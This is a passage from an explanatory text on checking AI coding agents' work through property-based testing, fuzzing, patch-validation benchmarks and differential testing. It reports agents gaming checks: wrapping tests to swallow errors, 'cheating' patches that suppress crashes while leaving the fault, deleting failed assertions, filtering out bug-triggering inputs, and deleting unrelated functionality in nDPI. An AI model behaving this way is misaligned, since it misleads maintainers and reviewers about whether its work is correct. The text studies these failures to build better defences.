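The best-known attempt to automate the whole process is the agent by Maaz and colleagues that mistook the Julian Easter dates for a bug. It ran Claude Opus 4.1 on 933 modules, at an average model cost of $5.56 per bug report. Of the sampled reports, 56% were valid, and 32% were both valid and worth reporting to maintainers. Maaz and colleagues estimate a cost of $9.93 per valid bug, and the same calculation gives about $17 per bug worth reporting. The real costs are probably somewhat higher, because the sample left out the lowest-scoring fifth of the reports.

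Several of the properties that exposed bugs were simple. NumPy's `wald` function draws random numbers from a distribution that has no negative values, but the agent found that the function sometimes returned negative numbers. In a toolkit for Amazon's cloud functions, the agent tested whether the pieces of a divided dictionary could be put back together. They couldn't, because the function that divided the dictionary kept returning the first piece.

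Other properties were rules that the software's developers had never intended. The `requests` library has a class called `LookupDict`, which inherits from Python's dictionary type. The agent inferred that the class should behave like a dictionary, but it doesn't. Someone had reported this in 2022, and a maintainer had replied that it wasn't meant to behave like one. The name and the parent class were reasonable evidence for the property, so reading the code more carefully might not have prevented the mistake. This kind of mistake is easier to avoid in an acceptance check for new work, because the person who requested the work can say what they meant.

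*Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, by Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, describes a second phase in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 tested 10 important packages several times each. The paper gives no new rate of valid reports, but the review was much stricter. A second agent first assessed whether each bug was real and how severe it was. Three paid experts then reviewed the high-priority bugs, spending an average of an hour on each, and the team dropped any bug that one of them was unsure about. At that rate, human review costs far more than generating the report. The team sent maintainers five bugs from the first phase, and three led to merged patches. One of the three was the NumPy bug, but the agent's fix for it was wrong and the researchers had to rewrite the calculation.

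Naziri and colleagues later ran the same agent with Claude Opus 5 on ten much larger programs, including the PostgreSQL database, the GCC compiler and the job scheduler cronie. Of the 30 failing tests they examined, only 9 revealed real faults. In their bug-finding runs, another agent discarded false alarms, and the researchers then read and reproduced each remaining candidate before reporting it. Maintainers had confirmed 109 of the 180 reports and rejected 3, and the rest were still pending. Other people had independently reported 44 of the confirmed bugs, which left 65 new ones.

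Only 24 of the 180 reported bugs were crashes, uncaught errors or hangs. The others were wrong results that a search for crashes would have missed. In one case, the agent wrote a 92-line Python model of cronie's manual and compared its predictions with cronie's output. According to the manual, the entry `*/2` in the day-of-week field means Sunday, Tuesday, Thursday and Saturday, but cronie also listed a run at midnight on Monday.

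### Properties that are too weak

A test that can never fail reports a pass whether or not the work is correct. In one run that Maaz and colleagues describe, the agent's test passed because the agent had wrapped it in code that caught every error. When the agent noticed this and removed the wrapper, the test failed and revealed a bug. More often, the test works properly but the rule is too weak, like "there are *k* shares" in the bill example.

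Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Superficial Tests*, built PROBE, a tool that finds weak properties by looking for wrong programs that satisfy them. After a property passes on the real code, one agent tries to write an incorrect implementation that also passes. If it succeeds, a second agent uses that implementation to write a stricter property, and the two agents repeat the process for a limited number of rounds. For example, an incorrect sorting function might return 0, 1, 2 and so on up to the length of the list, which would pass a property that checks only whether the output is in order. Also requiring the output to contain the original items would rule out this function.

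Li and colleagues express this in terms of sets. Let *S* be the set of correct input-output pairs and *A<sub>i</sub>* the set that property *i* accepts. If every property is valid, then

*S* ⊆ *A*<sub>1</sub> ∩ *A*<sub>2</sub> ∩ … ∩ *A<sub>n</sub>*.

Each added property can only shrink the right-hand side, so fewer wrong programs pass. But if a property is invalid, the intersection no longer contains all of *S*, and the check will reject some correct work.

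PROBE's results support the method. Li and colleagues counted how many mutants of 82 library functions the tests detected. With the same Qwen model, tests written in one attempt detected 68.2% and PROBE's tests detected 78.0%. On a partly different set of functions, removing the search for wrong implementations lowered the share detected by 7.5 to 11.6 percentage points, depending on the model. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.5 without that search, detected 70.8% of the mutants. All 20 of its tests that reviewers examined were valid, compared with 19 of PROBE's, so cautious properties can be correct and still miss many mutants.

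Mutants can also show which requirements lack a test. *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?* (2023) introduced mutants that each violate one documented property, and found that GPT-4 wrote correct tests for only 21% of the properties in the documentation. For the bill, three mutants would be enough: one loses the remainder, one charges all of it to the first person, and one returns too few shares. If any of them passes the tests, a rule is missing or the generator never produces an input on which that mutant is wrong.

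### Generators that avoid the fault

A strong property can't expose a fault if the generator leaves out the inputs that trigger it. To keep the test data tidy, someone might generate each bill by multiplying a random share by a random number of people. Every bill would then divide evenly, and the faulty function would pass however long the test ran. The same thing happens if the test generates bills at random but discards those that leave a remainder.

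Models often write property tests that exclude the inputs that would trigger a bug. In *PBT-Bench*, Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026) put 365 bugs into 40 Python libraries and asked agents to expose them by testing properties taken from the documentation. The agents found between 42.1% and 83.4% of the bugs, depending on the model. In a sample of failures, 31% occurred because agents used Hypothesis's `assume` function, which discards inputs that don't meet a condition, to discard the inputs that would have triggered the bug. Another 31% occurred because the generators' range didn't include those inputs.

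Newer models do a little better, and instructions make a large difference. Claude Opus 5 found 88% of the bugs when Shukla and colleagues ran the same benchmark. Claude Opus 4.8's score rose from 39.3% to 81.2% when Jing and colleagues told it to use Hypothesis and cover the whole documented specification. Given an open-ended request for a failing test, it had tended to stop after exposing one bug.

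The opposite mistake is to draw mostly invalid inputs. Running the function on them may produce failures that don't matter, and discarding them may leave almost nothing to test. Suppose a function requires a sorted list. A random list of ten different numbers has a 1 in 3,628,800 chance of being in order, so a generator that filters random lists would almost never produce one that long. The generator should instead sort each list it draws.

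Building valid inputs directly also works for more complicated rules. Naziri and colleagues describe a function in JAX, a library for numerical computing, that averages values over groups of devices. Every device must belong to exactly one group, and random groups rarely satisfy this rule. The agent's generator gave each device a random label and grouped devices with the same label, so every generated grouping was valid.

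PROBE finds many such conditions by reading the code for checks that raise an error. Its example is Python's covariance function, which rejects lists of different lengths or with fewer than two items. This is sensible for a mature library but dangerous in an acceptance check, because errors in the code under test could then restrict which inputs are tested. If the agent's bill function raised an error for every bill with a remainder, the generator would exclude those bills. The conditions should come from the requirements, and an error on a valid input should count as a failure.

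Discarding inputs can hide this kind of fault even when the generator is good. Naziri and colleagues examined a PostgreSQL test that skipped any query the database refused to run, so it could never detect when the database wrongly refused a valid one. In another case, the agent reported a real failure in PyTorch but then wrote a final test that no longer generated the input that caused it. Naziri and colleagues recommend keeping the agent's reports as well as its tests, and recording the inputs it excludes.

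Several simple measurements reveal a poor generator:

- Count how many draws the test discards and why. Hypothesis raises an error by itself if a test filters out too many.
- Sort the remaining draws into categories that matter for the task. With even draws and one to ten people, about 71% of the bills should leave a remainder. If none do, the generator is at fault.
- Read a sample. Kiro suggests Tyche, a tool that displays the generated inputs and the code they reach. None of the three traffic-light inputs that Kiro prints includes a command to turn a light green. Three inputs are too few to judge a generator, but one that never gave this command would hardly test the rule against two green lights.
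- Run the test on a mutant whose fault depends on a rare but valid input, such as a bill smaller than the number of people.

Code coverage, the share of the code that the tests execute, can also reveal parts of the program that the generated inputs never reach. High coverage is weaker evidence that the tests would find a fault, because a single test that splits a 100-cent bill among four people executes every line of the faulty function and still gets the right answer.

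## Fuzzing: searching for crashes with mutated inputs

Code coverage can also guide a search for crashes. A coverage-guided fuzzer runs a program on many mutated inputs, keeps those that reach new code to mutate further, and reports those that crash the program. Because it uses crashes as its oracle, it can start testing almost any program that reads data.

### How coverage guides the search

Suppose an agent has written a function that reads image files. A fuzzer would test it in five steps.

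1. The tester collects a few valid images, called seeds. They form the initial corpus, the set of inputs that the fuzzer draws on.
2. The fuzzer picks an input from the corpus and mutates it. It might flip a bit, overwrite a byte, repeat a stretch of data or join parts of two images.
3. The fuzzer runs the function on the result. The compiler has instrumented the function, which means it has added small pieces of code that record which branches each run takes.
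4. If the run took a branch that no earlier input had taken, the fuzzer adds the new input to the corpus. Otherwise, it discards the input.
5. If the function crashed, hung or used too much memory, the fuzzer saves the input as a counterexample. It then returns to step 2, often thousands of times a second.

The fourth step makes a large difference. Suppose the function decodes a file only if its first four bytes are FIMG, and it compares them one at a time. A byte has 256 possible values, so blind guessing needs about 256<sup>4</sup>, or 4.3 billion, tries on average, which takes about five days at 10,000 runs a second.

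With coverage feedback, the fuzzer can find one byte at a time. An input that starts with F passes the first comparison and takes a new branch, so the fuzzer keeps it and mutates it until the second byte is I. If each mutation changes one of the four bytes at random, it has a 1 in 4 chance of hitting the right position and a 1 in 256 chance of picking the right value. Each letter therefore takes about 1,024 tries and all four take about 4,096, or less than half a second. For a guard of *n* bytes, blind guessing takes about 256<sup>*n*</sup> tries and this guided search takes about 256*n*<sup>2</sup>.

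The advantage disappears if the function compares all four bytes as a single number. An input with three correct letters then takes the same branch as one with none, so the fuzzer discards it. A common remedy is to give the fuzzer a dictionary of values that appear in the code.

Compression, encodings and complicated file formats cause similar trouble. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested ordinary fuzzing on the 63 vulnerabilities in the scored projects from the final of the AI Cyber Challenge. The US defence research agency DARPA ran this contest from 2023 to 2025 for autonomous systems that find and repair vulnerabilities in open-source software. With 16 processor cores and up to six hours per run, fuzzing found 30 of the 40 vulnerabilities in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where inputs often had to follow stricter formats and the available seeds were worse.

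The finalists' systems found another 22, and Zhang and colleagues attribute most of this advantage to language models. A model can read the code, infer that the input must be a PDF containing a compressed stream, and build one. Six of the seven teams used models to create seeds, each by having the model write a Python script that generates them.

### Harnesses and sanitizers

A fuzzer produces bytes, and a harness is a small program that passes those bytes to the code under test. The fuzzer can't find crashes in a function that no harness reaches. Before accepting a run with no crashes as evidence, the acceptance check should use a coverage report to confirm that the harness executed the lines the agent changed.

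Many memory errors don't crash a program by themselves. Meta's example is a C function that copies its input into an eight-byte buffer without checking the length. An eight-letter word needs nine bytes, because C marks the end of a string with a zero. The ninth byte overwrites whatever is next in memory, and the program may keep running with no sign of the error. AddressSanitizer, a tool built into common C compilers, adds checks to memory accesses and stops the program with a report when an access is out of bounds.

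Other errors need other sanitizers. One vulnerability in the AI Cyber Challenge was an integer overflow in the video decoder dav1d. AddressSanitizer doesn't detect this overflow, but UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer does. Several teams ran UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer, but only one handled the vulnerability correctly.

Confirming a crash can also take more than one run. A vulnerability in systemd, which manages services on Linux, caused a crash only on the second run. The organisers ran each input 100 times by default. Some teams' systems ran each input only once and threw away valid counterexamples.

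There are two obvious ways to repair the eight-byte buffer. The function could copy only the first seven letters of a longer word, silently cutting off the rest, or it could refuse the word and return an error. Both repairs stop the overflow, so both survive fuzzing, but a sanitizer can't determine which behaviour the program's users need.

### Repairs that only stop the crash

Repairing a security bug is the clearest case for using fuzzing to decide whether to accept an agent's work, because the task starts with a counterexample, an input that crashes the program. The patch should stop that crash without breaking anything else. AutoPatchBench, which Meta released in April 2025, tested how reliable this approach is. It contains 136 vulnerabilities that fuzzers had found in real C and C++ projects, each with a human-written fix.

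Meta's own trial used 113 of the simpler vulnerabilities and a basic repair program. The program gave a language model the crash report and the functions named in it, asked for a new version of one function, and returned any errors for another attempt. The patches then went through three stages:

1. The patched program had to build and no longer crash on the original input.
2. It had to survive ten minutes of new fuzzing with the original harness.
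3. Its internal state had to match that of the program with the human fix. Meta ran both versions on inputs from fuzzing and used a debugger to compare arguments, return values and local variables after the patched code had run.

About 60% of the attempts passed the first stage, whichever model wrote them, but only about 5% to 11% passed all three. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, 69 patches (61.1%) passed the first stage and 6 (5.3%) passed all three. These models are now old, and the repair program made them fix a function in the crash report even when the cause lay elsewhere, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents.

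The trial is still informative about the checks. Another model, Llama 4 Maverick, produced 73 patches that passed the first stage. Ten minutes of fuzzing eliminated 29 of them, and security experts accepted only 5 of the remaining 44.

The comparison of program state caught 32 of the 39 wrong patches. The other 7 passed the entire check, along with all 5 correct patches, so fewer than half of the 12 that passed were right. Meta reports an accuracy of 84.1% for the comparison, but rejecting all 44 patches would have been 88.6% accurate. The comparison is still useful because it reduced the number of patches for experts to review from 44 to 12 without losing a correct one. Five correct patches are too few to show that it rarely rejects good work.

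Some of the wrong patches prevented the crash by removing or changing code but left the underlying fault in place. Meta calls this cheating and saw it more often when the model had to try again within the same conversation. Meta suggests letting the model say it can't fix the bug, though this might reduce the number of successful repairs.

### Adding tests for the right behaviour

Many projects also run their existing tests on a repair, which should catch some of the damage that fuzzing misses. *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much still goes undetected. Its benchmark, PVBench, has 209 vulnerabilities from 20 C and C++ projects. For each one, the developers had fixed the bug and added a test that checks for the correct behavior on the input that used to crash the program.

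Three repair systems, each run separately with GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, produced 2,952 patches that stopped the crash and passed the existing tests. Of these, 1,250 (42.3%) failed tests the developers had added. The failure rate ranged from 32.3% to 49.8% across the six combinations.

One of the bugs was in PHP's `range` function, which crashed when called with 9.9 as the start and the string "0" as the end. PHP should convert the string and count down from 9.9 to 0.9. The generated patch instead raised an error unless both values were strings. It prevented the crash and passed PHP's existing tests, none of which covered this mixture of types. The developers' test checked for the ten correct numbers and exposed the mistake.

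More than half of the 1,250 failures broke the program's specification in this way. Another 41% changed a different function from the one the developers had fixed, usually to suppress the problem where it surfaced. Generating more patches wouldn't necessarily help, since for 28% of the vulnerabilities, every plausible patch the systems produced in up to 30 attempts failed the added tests.

Some of the added tests compare exact error messages, so they may reject an acceptable repair that words its message differently. The tests also let through patches that evaded a check instead of fixing the cause. Yu and colleagues found 172 of these when they reviewed the 1,702 patches that passed. Some deleted the failed assertion, and others allocated far more memory than the program needed.

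### What current agents still get wrong

Newer agents are much better at stopping crashes, but the gap remains. In *PatchBench*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 11 agents on 213 vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects. They chose bugs whose fix lay outside the functions in the crash report, so an agent had to trace the problem back to its source. They also moved each bug into a newer version of its project and rewrote the surrounding code, because about a quarter of agents' patches on an older benchmark had closely resembled the historical fix.

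To test the patches, Shen and colleagues first looked for other inputs that triggered the same bug. They ran two fuzzers on the vulnerable program for ten minutes each. A directed fuzzer started from the original crashing input and followed the same path through the program before branching off, while the other explored the program more widely. The directed fuzzer found a median of 33 new crashing inputs per vulnerability, compared with 4 for the other, so a check of a known bug should start near that bug.

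The fuzzers also produced harmless inputs, which Shen and colleagues used to check whether the patch had preserved the program's behaviour. On these inputs, the patched program had to avoid sanitizer errors and give the same final output as a version with a carefully reviewed fix. It also had to pass the project's unit tests. Comparing final outputs avoids a weakness of AutoPatchBench's method, which compares internal states even though these can differ between two correct repairs.

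On average, the agents stopped the original crash in 83.1% of tasks but passed every check in only 45.3%. The table shows four of the agents.

| Agent | Stops the original crash | Stops related crashes too | Preserves behaviour | Passes every check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% |
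| OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 64.8% | 44.1% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 56.8% | 42.3% |

If the only check were replaying the original crash, GPT-5 would score almost as high as the best agents and far above Gemini 3.5 Flash, which solved slightly more tasks. Agents probably do better on ordinary bugs, because the benchmark excludes bugs that an agent could fix at the point of the crash. Raising Codex's budget per task from $5 to $15 only increased its score from 59.2% to 61.5%, and raising it to $25 brought no further improvement.

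The most common mistake, a local guard near the crash, accounted for 41 of the 81 Codex patches that stopped the original crash but failed another check. In RDKit, a chemistry library, Codex enlarged one array just before the overflow, but the same bad values could still overflow other arrays. A different agent stopped a crash in nDPI, which analyses network traffic, by deleting the code that extracted information from encrypted connections.

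Comparing outputs caught incorrect patches that the other checks missed. Without it, the agents' scores would have been 8.1 points higher on average. Shen and colleagues read the 18 Codex patches that failed only this comparison and found that all of them were wrong. However, 7.1% of the Codex patches that passed every check left part of the cause in place.

### How the AI Cyber Challenge judged patches

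DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) describes how the organisers scored patches from seven autonomous systems. They applied each patch separately to the original code, rebuilt the program and ran all available functional tests, including any they had written themselves. A patch couldn't earn points by changing the harness or the tests.

After the deadline, the organisers combined their own crashing inputs with those from every team and grouped them by the vulnerability they triggered. A patch counted as a repair only if it stopped every input in the group. In the guide's example, three teams and the organisers together have five inputs for one vulnerability, so a team that found only one of them would still have to stop all five. A patch that blocked only its own team's input would fail if another team had found a different input that triggered the same bug.

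The guide also bans what DARPA calls "Superman defenses", unrealistic patches that hide a problem. Its example is a program that frees the same piece of memory twice. Removing every call that frees memory would stop the crash, but the program would then never free any memory. DARPA left further review, by people as well as programs, until after the round.

A successful patch earned up to six points and a crashing input up to two, with less for late submissions. DARPA then multiplied a team's score on each challenge by

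1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>4</sup>,

where *r* is the share of its submissions that were accurate. If half were inaccurate, the team lost only about 6% of its points. If three-quarters were, it lost 32%. This suits a contest that rewards experiments, but a project deciding what to merge would need a much harsher penalty, because it has to live with every wrong patch it accepts.

Manual review was needed to catch wrong patches that passed the automated checks. Zhang and colleagues ran two other agents with older Claude models on the final's vulnerabilities and had two experts read the patches that passed the build, the crash replay and the functional tests. The experts judged 20 of 53 patches from Claude Code wrong (38%), and 26 of 57 from a simpler agent (46%). One patch to an image library prevented the crash but produced the wrong colours along edges. Others stopped an infinite loop by adding an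 arbitrary limit on the number of repetitions.

The two highest-scoring teams did better, with 16% and 21% of their patches inaccurate. Two of the seven teams, Shellphish and Fuzzing Brain, also fuzzed their patches before submitting them. All of Shellphish's patches were accurate, but only 23.3% of Fuzzing Brain's were, mostly because it submitted bursts of invalid patches on one or two challenges. Fuzzing patches may help, but it doesn't make up for poor control over which patches a system submits.

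### Using fuzzing in an acceptance check

These results suggest the following procedure for a patch that claims to fix a crash:

1. Decide what the program should do with the crashing input, and write that down as a test. It may have to return a result, as in the PHP example, and not just an error.
2. Run a directed fuzzer on the old version, starting from the crashing input, to collect related crashes. Replay all of them on the patched version with the same sanitizer.
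3. Fuzz the patched version itself, in case the patch has introduced a new fault.
4. Run the old and patched versions on inputs that the old one handled without error, and look into any difference in output that the patch wasn't meant to cause. No reviewed fix exists at this point, so the old version has to serve as the reference.
5. Run the project's tests, then have someone read the patch to see whether it removes the cause or only guards the place where the program crashed.

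Fuzzing in these benchmarks usually ran for ten minutes. A later section explains how to estimate the risk that remains when a search finds nothing.

Fuzzing is most useful for parsers, decoders and protocol handlers, because crashes are a good oracle for such code, inputs are easy to generate, and coverage feedback works well. Code in C or C++ benefits most, since a small mistake there can corrupt memory and give an attacker control. When an agent changes such code, the check should include fuzzing even if the task was unrelated to security.

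Fuzzing is a poor first choice for code that typically fails by returning a wrong answer, such as the function that lost a cent when it split a bill. The tester can still use it by adding a property check to the harness that aborts the program whenever the shares don't add up to the bill. The fuzzer treats the violation like any other crash, and coverage feedback helps it find inputs that random draws would miss.

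Programs that need highly structured input take more preparation to fuzz. A compiler rejects most mutated text before its later stages run, so testers use generators that write whole valid programs. For other formats, a model can write a script that builds valid files for the fuzzer to mutate. If a checksum or encryption keeps mutated input from reaching some of the code, the harness can often call that code directly, but the tester then has to confirm that any crash can also happen in the complete program.

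## Differential testing: comparing the work with a reference

Differential testing can find wrong answers that never cause a crash. The tester runs the submitted work and a reference on the same generated inputs and investigates every disagreement.

Suppose an agent rewrites a slow function that returns the most common word in a text. The old version rescans the whole text for every word, and the new one keeps a running count. Comparing the two versions takes four steps.

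1. A generator draws a text. It should use a small vocabulary, perhaps five words, because in a short text drawn from a large dictionary almost every word appears only once.
2. The check runs both functions on the text, starting from the same state.
3. It compares the answers, ignoring differences that don't matter for the task, such as a trailing space.
4. If the answers differ, the check confirms and shrinks the failure, and a person or a model decides which function is wrong. It may be the old one, or neither if the requirements allow both answers.

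### Choosing a reference

For the word counter, the reference is the previous version. For a program that implements a public standard, such as a compiler or a file parser, a competing product can serve as the reference. If neither exists, the tester can often write a slow, simple version in a few lines. It may handle only small inputs, but many faults show up on small inputs.

A human fix for the same problem is a very informative reference, but new submissions rarely have one, so comparing against human fixes is mainly useful for benchmarks and audits of past work.

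### Differences that are not faults

In the text "tea milk tea milk", both words are equally common. If the documentation doesn't say which one to return, the check should compare how often the word returned by the work and the word returned by the reference occur, not the words themselves. Discarding every text with a tie would also stop the false alarms, but the check would then miss a function that crashes on ties.

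Some programs give different answers on different runs because they depend on the clock, random numbers or the order in which parallel threads finish. The tester can fix the clock and the random seed, then run the reference twice. Any remaining difference between the two runs is noise, and the comparison with the agent's work has to allow for it.

Undefined behaviour is harder to handle. The C standard places no requirements on what a program does after certain errors, such as adding 1 to the largest signed integer. Two correct compilers can compile such a program into executables that print different numbers, so their disagreement is not evidence of a compiler bug. The 1999 version of the standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, and a generator of C programs has to avoid all of them. The shrinking step has to avoid them too, because deleting the line that gives a variable its value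 can make a valid program undefined.

### Claude's C compiler

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents at Anthropic wrote a C compiler in early 2026. The agents ran Claude Opus 4.6 for two weeks without internet access and produced about 100,000 lines of Rust over nearly 2,000 sessions, which cost just under $20,000. The compiler could build the Linux kernel for three processor families, though it relied on GCC, the standard open-source compiler, for one boot stage on x86 machines. It also compiled large programs such as the PostgreSQL database and passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, including GCC's "torture" suite.

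The agents had already used GCC as a reference. While working on the kernel, they all ran into the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini therefore wrote a test script that compiled a random majority of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault involved one of the files in the smaller group, and an agent could narrow it down by compiling more of them with GCC. The script helped the agents locate bugs, but only those that the kernel's code triggered.

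Randomly generated programs soon revealed other bugs. In an essay of 2 March, Regehr (2026) cites results from a GitHub issue in which the compiler miscompiled 14 of 101 programs generated by Csmith and 5 of 101 generated by YARPGen, silently translating them into machine code that does the wrong thing. Regehr's research group had built both generators, and each had exposed hundreds of compiler bugs.

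The two generators need different oracles. Csmith can't predict what its programs should print, so the tester compiles each one with two compilers, or with and without optimisation, and compares the output. YARPGen has what amounts to a built-in interpreter, so it can predict the output and needs no second compiler. Its prediction can also expose a mistake that every available compiler makes. Csmith protects risky operations, such as division, with checks that run inside the generated program. *Random Testing for C and C++ Compilers with YARPGen* (Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr) presents a way to avoid undefined behaviour without such checks.

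Regehr started with YARPGen. A tool called C-Vise shrank each failing program, typically to a few lines, and Regehr then asked Codex to fix the bug and add a regression test. The only guidance Codex received was the small program and access to GCC and LLVM as references. After 11 fixes, an overnight run of about 200,000 YARPGen programs produced no miscompilation. A similar run with Csmith was also clean, even though every fix had started from a YARPGen failure, so the two generators had probably been exposing many of the same faults. A later section explains how much evidence a clean run of this length provides.

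The bugs were basic. One reduced program divides the unsigned number 3,357,492,005 by 3, which should give 1,119,164,001. It probably triggered a fault that Codex found in the code for dividing by a constant. The compiler treated many unsigned 32-bit numbers as if they fitted into the signed range, which ends at 2,147,483,647. Read as a signed number, the same bits represent −937,475,291, and the answer becomes −312,491,763.

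Codex made one bad mistake, when C-Vise had shrunk a program into one with undefined behaviour. Regehr noticed and discarded the change. It is unclear whether the other fixes are good in any sense beyond passing the tests, since Regehr chose not to study the compiler's code.

Regehr's later essay on executable oracles puts the number of miscompilation bugs at 34, not 11. Regehr gives no breakdown, so the figures can't be reconciled exactly. The 11 are fixes, some of which corrected more than one mistake. The 34 may also include bugs found after the first essay, which invited readers to continue fuzzing. The 19 failures in the GitHub issue are failing programs, and one bug can make several programs fail.

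Both generators produce only valid programs, so they can't show whether a compiler rejects invalid ones. Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* found that Claude's compiler accepts many programs it should reject, such as ones that do arithmetic on a struct (a group of variables). Differential testing could also find these faults if the tester gave both compilers invalid programs and compared which ones each rejected.

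Building a generator used to take specialists a long time, but agents now do much of the work. Lebar (2026), in *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit*, had agents write a fuzzer for ptxas, Nvidia's closed-source compiler for its graphics chips, and read none of the fuzzer's code. The fuzzer found 40 miscompiled programs in three days and about 80 a week later, although some of them probably share a cause. Nobody outside Nvidia could fix the bugs, so after each discovery the agents changed the generator to avoid triggering that bug again. Bugs also stay unfixed during an acceptance check that must finish testing a submission before the agent can revise it.

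### Comparing patches with the human fix

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, used differential testing to audit patches that SWE-bench Verified had marked as correct. They took 877 plausible patches from three agent systems and compared each one with the developers' own fix. Random inputs would have been a poor way to do this, since most of a large project's behaviour has nothing to do with a given patch. Their tool, PatchDiff, looks for inputs near the changed code instead:

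1. It skips patches that are identical to the human fix except for comments.
2. It runs the project's tests and records which functions lead to the code that either patch changed. From these it selects up to ten functions that the tests call directly, preferring those closest to the change.
3. For each function, it shows GPT-4o mini both patches and the relevant code, and asks for ten test files that pass with one patch and fail with the other. If a test fails with both, the model gets two chances to repair it.
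4. It runs each remaining test 20 times with each patch. It keeps a test only if it passes every time with one patch and fails at least once with the other.

The last step removes most tests that fail at random about half the time. It is weaker against tests that rarely fail. If a test fails at random in a share *q* of runs, whichever patch is in place, the chance of keeping it is

2*s*(1 − *s*), where *s* = (1 − *q*)<sup>20</sup>.

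This reaches 50% when *q* is about 3.4%. A check that rejects work automatically should therefore rerun any test that failed on some runs but not all.

PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 29.6% of the plausible patches. One of these patches addressed a bug in SymPy, a mathematics library. With automatic evaluation switched off, creating an ordinary point failed with an error that wrongly reported imaginary coordinates. The human fix corrected the check for imaginary numbers, while the agent's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off. PatchDiff's test exposes the difference by creating a point with an imaginary coordinate while evaluation is off, which the agent's version accepts and the human version rejects.

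Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the differing patches and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct. They couldn't decide about the other 51, usually because the issue didn't specify the behaviour in question. In one case, a plotting library had to save a figure to a file. After the file was loaded, the figure's drawing surface was still accessible with the human patch but not with the agent's, and nobody had specified whether it should be.

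If the 22 wrong patches are typical of those that differed, about 11% of all plausible patches were wrong. This estimate includes wrong patches that the project's full test suite caught and PatchDiff missed. The wrong patches raised the three systems' scores by an average of 6.4 percentage points (6.2 in the paper's abstract). The estimate counts none of the 51 undecided patches as wrong, so the true share may be higher. The systems tested are also now old.

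Half of the 22 wrong patches had passed every test the developers wrote, so the comparison added information that more fixed tests would not have supplied. Eight of the 22 were wrong because of a change that the human fix didn't contain, so reviewers should look closely at anything a patch does beyond the request.

Wang and colleagues also tried two general test generators, Pynguin and CoverUp, on 133 of the patches. Neither produced a test that distinguished a patch from the human fix, while PatchDiff did so for 56. This was partly because technical problems limited Pynguin to writing tests for 3 patches and CoverUp for 40. The two tools also aimed to cover as much code as possible, which was not PatchDiff's goal.

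For new work, the check can run the same search against the old version, but it then has to separate intended changes from accidental ones, as ORION tries to do.

### Ports that must give identical output

A port, which translates a program into another programming language, avoids most of these ambiguities because the old program defines the right answer. In *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI*, Kling (2026), the founder of the Ladybird web browser project, describes porting part of the browser's JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust. Kling used Claude Code and Codex to write about 25,000 lines in two weeks. Kling chose what to port and in what order, and steered the agents with hundreds of small prompts, so they didn't work autonomously.

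From the start, Kling required output that matched the old version byte for byte. The ported code turns a script into a syntax tree and then into bytecode, the instructions that the engine executes. Kling compared the trees and the bytecode, so a difference in the tree would point to a fault in the parser, and a difference only in the bytecode would point to a fault in bytecode generation. The port caused no regressions on 52,898 tests from test262, the standard JavaScript test suite, or on 12,461 of Ladybird's own tests. Kling also browsed the web with both versions running side by side and compared their output for every script. By the end of February, Ladybird had enabled the Rust version by default on all platforms (Ladybird, 2026).

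Identical output is a stricter requirement than correct behaviour. Many different bytecode sequences could run a script correctly, but Kling's rule allowed only one. The Rust code therefore has to imitate details of the C++ version, such as how it assigns values to registers. Kling plans to simplify the Rust code after retiring the C++ version. The rule also preserves any bug in the old version. Both drawbacks are reasonable for a port, since the rule leaves almost nothing to judgement in the comparison and the project can fix old bugs separately.

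*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a much larger port that also relied on tests. About 64 Claude agents at a time translated Bun, which runs JavaScript outside the browser, from 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust. Two other agents tried to find faults in each piece of code. Sumner merged the port after 11 days, once it passed Bun's entire test suite, which makes about a million or more checks on each operating system. The port still introduced 19 known regressions, all of which the team has fixed.

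Comparing the old and new versions would probably have exposed some of these regressions. For example, Bun used to ignore the last byte of a UTF-16 text if the number of bytes was odd, but the new version crashed. If a generator begins each input with the two-byte mark that identifies UTF-16 and adds random bytes, about half of its inputs will trigger the crash. Another regression appeared only in the release build, where Rust removes debug assertions, because one of those assertions contained a function call that the program needed. Comparing debug builds would have missed it, so the check should use the build that users will receive.

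Requiring identical output everywhere would not have suited Bun. One test expected an error from a configuration file with 25,000 levels of nesting, because the Zig version ran out of stack space. The Rust version needed less stack and read the file. Bun also handles networks, files and timing, which are harder to reproduce than the compilation of a script to bytecode. A sensible compromise is to require identical output from the deterministic parts, such as parsers, and to test the rest in other ways.

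### When both programs make the same mistake

The main objection to differential testing is that two programs can agree and both be wrong. If two programs each failed on one input in 1,000, and their failures were independent, they would fail together on only one in a million. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether independently written programs fail independently. They had 27 programmers at two universities implement the same specification without communicating. The program had to decide, from points on a radar screen, whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version passed 200 tests and then ran on a million random cases. Versions failed on the same case significantly more often than independence would predict.

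In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 23 models, five agent tools and three programming languages. Of the 69 combinations tested, 48 produced programs that passed the 200 tests. On a million new cases, 27 of these programs never failed. On 429 of the cases, at least two of the others failed together, whereas about 115 such cases would be expected if the programs failed independently.

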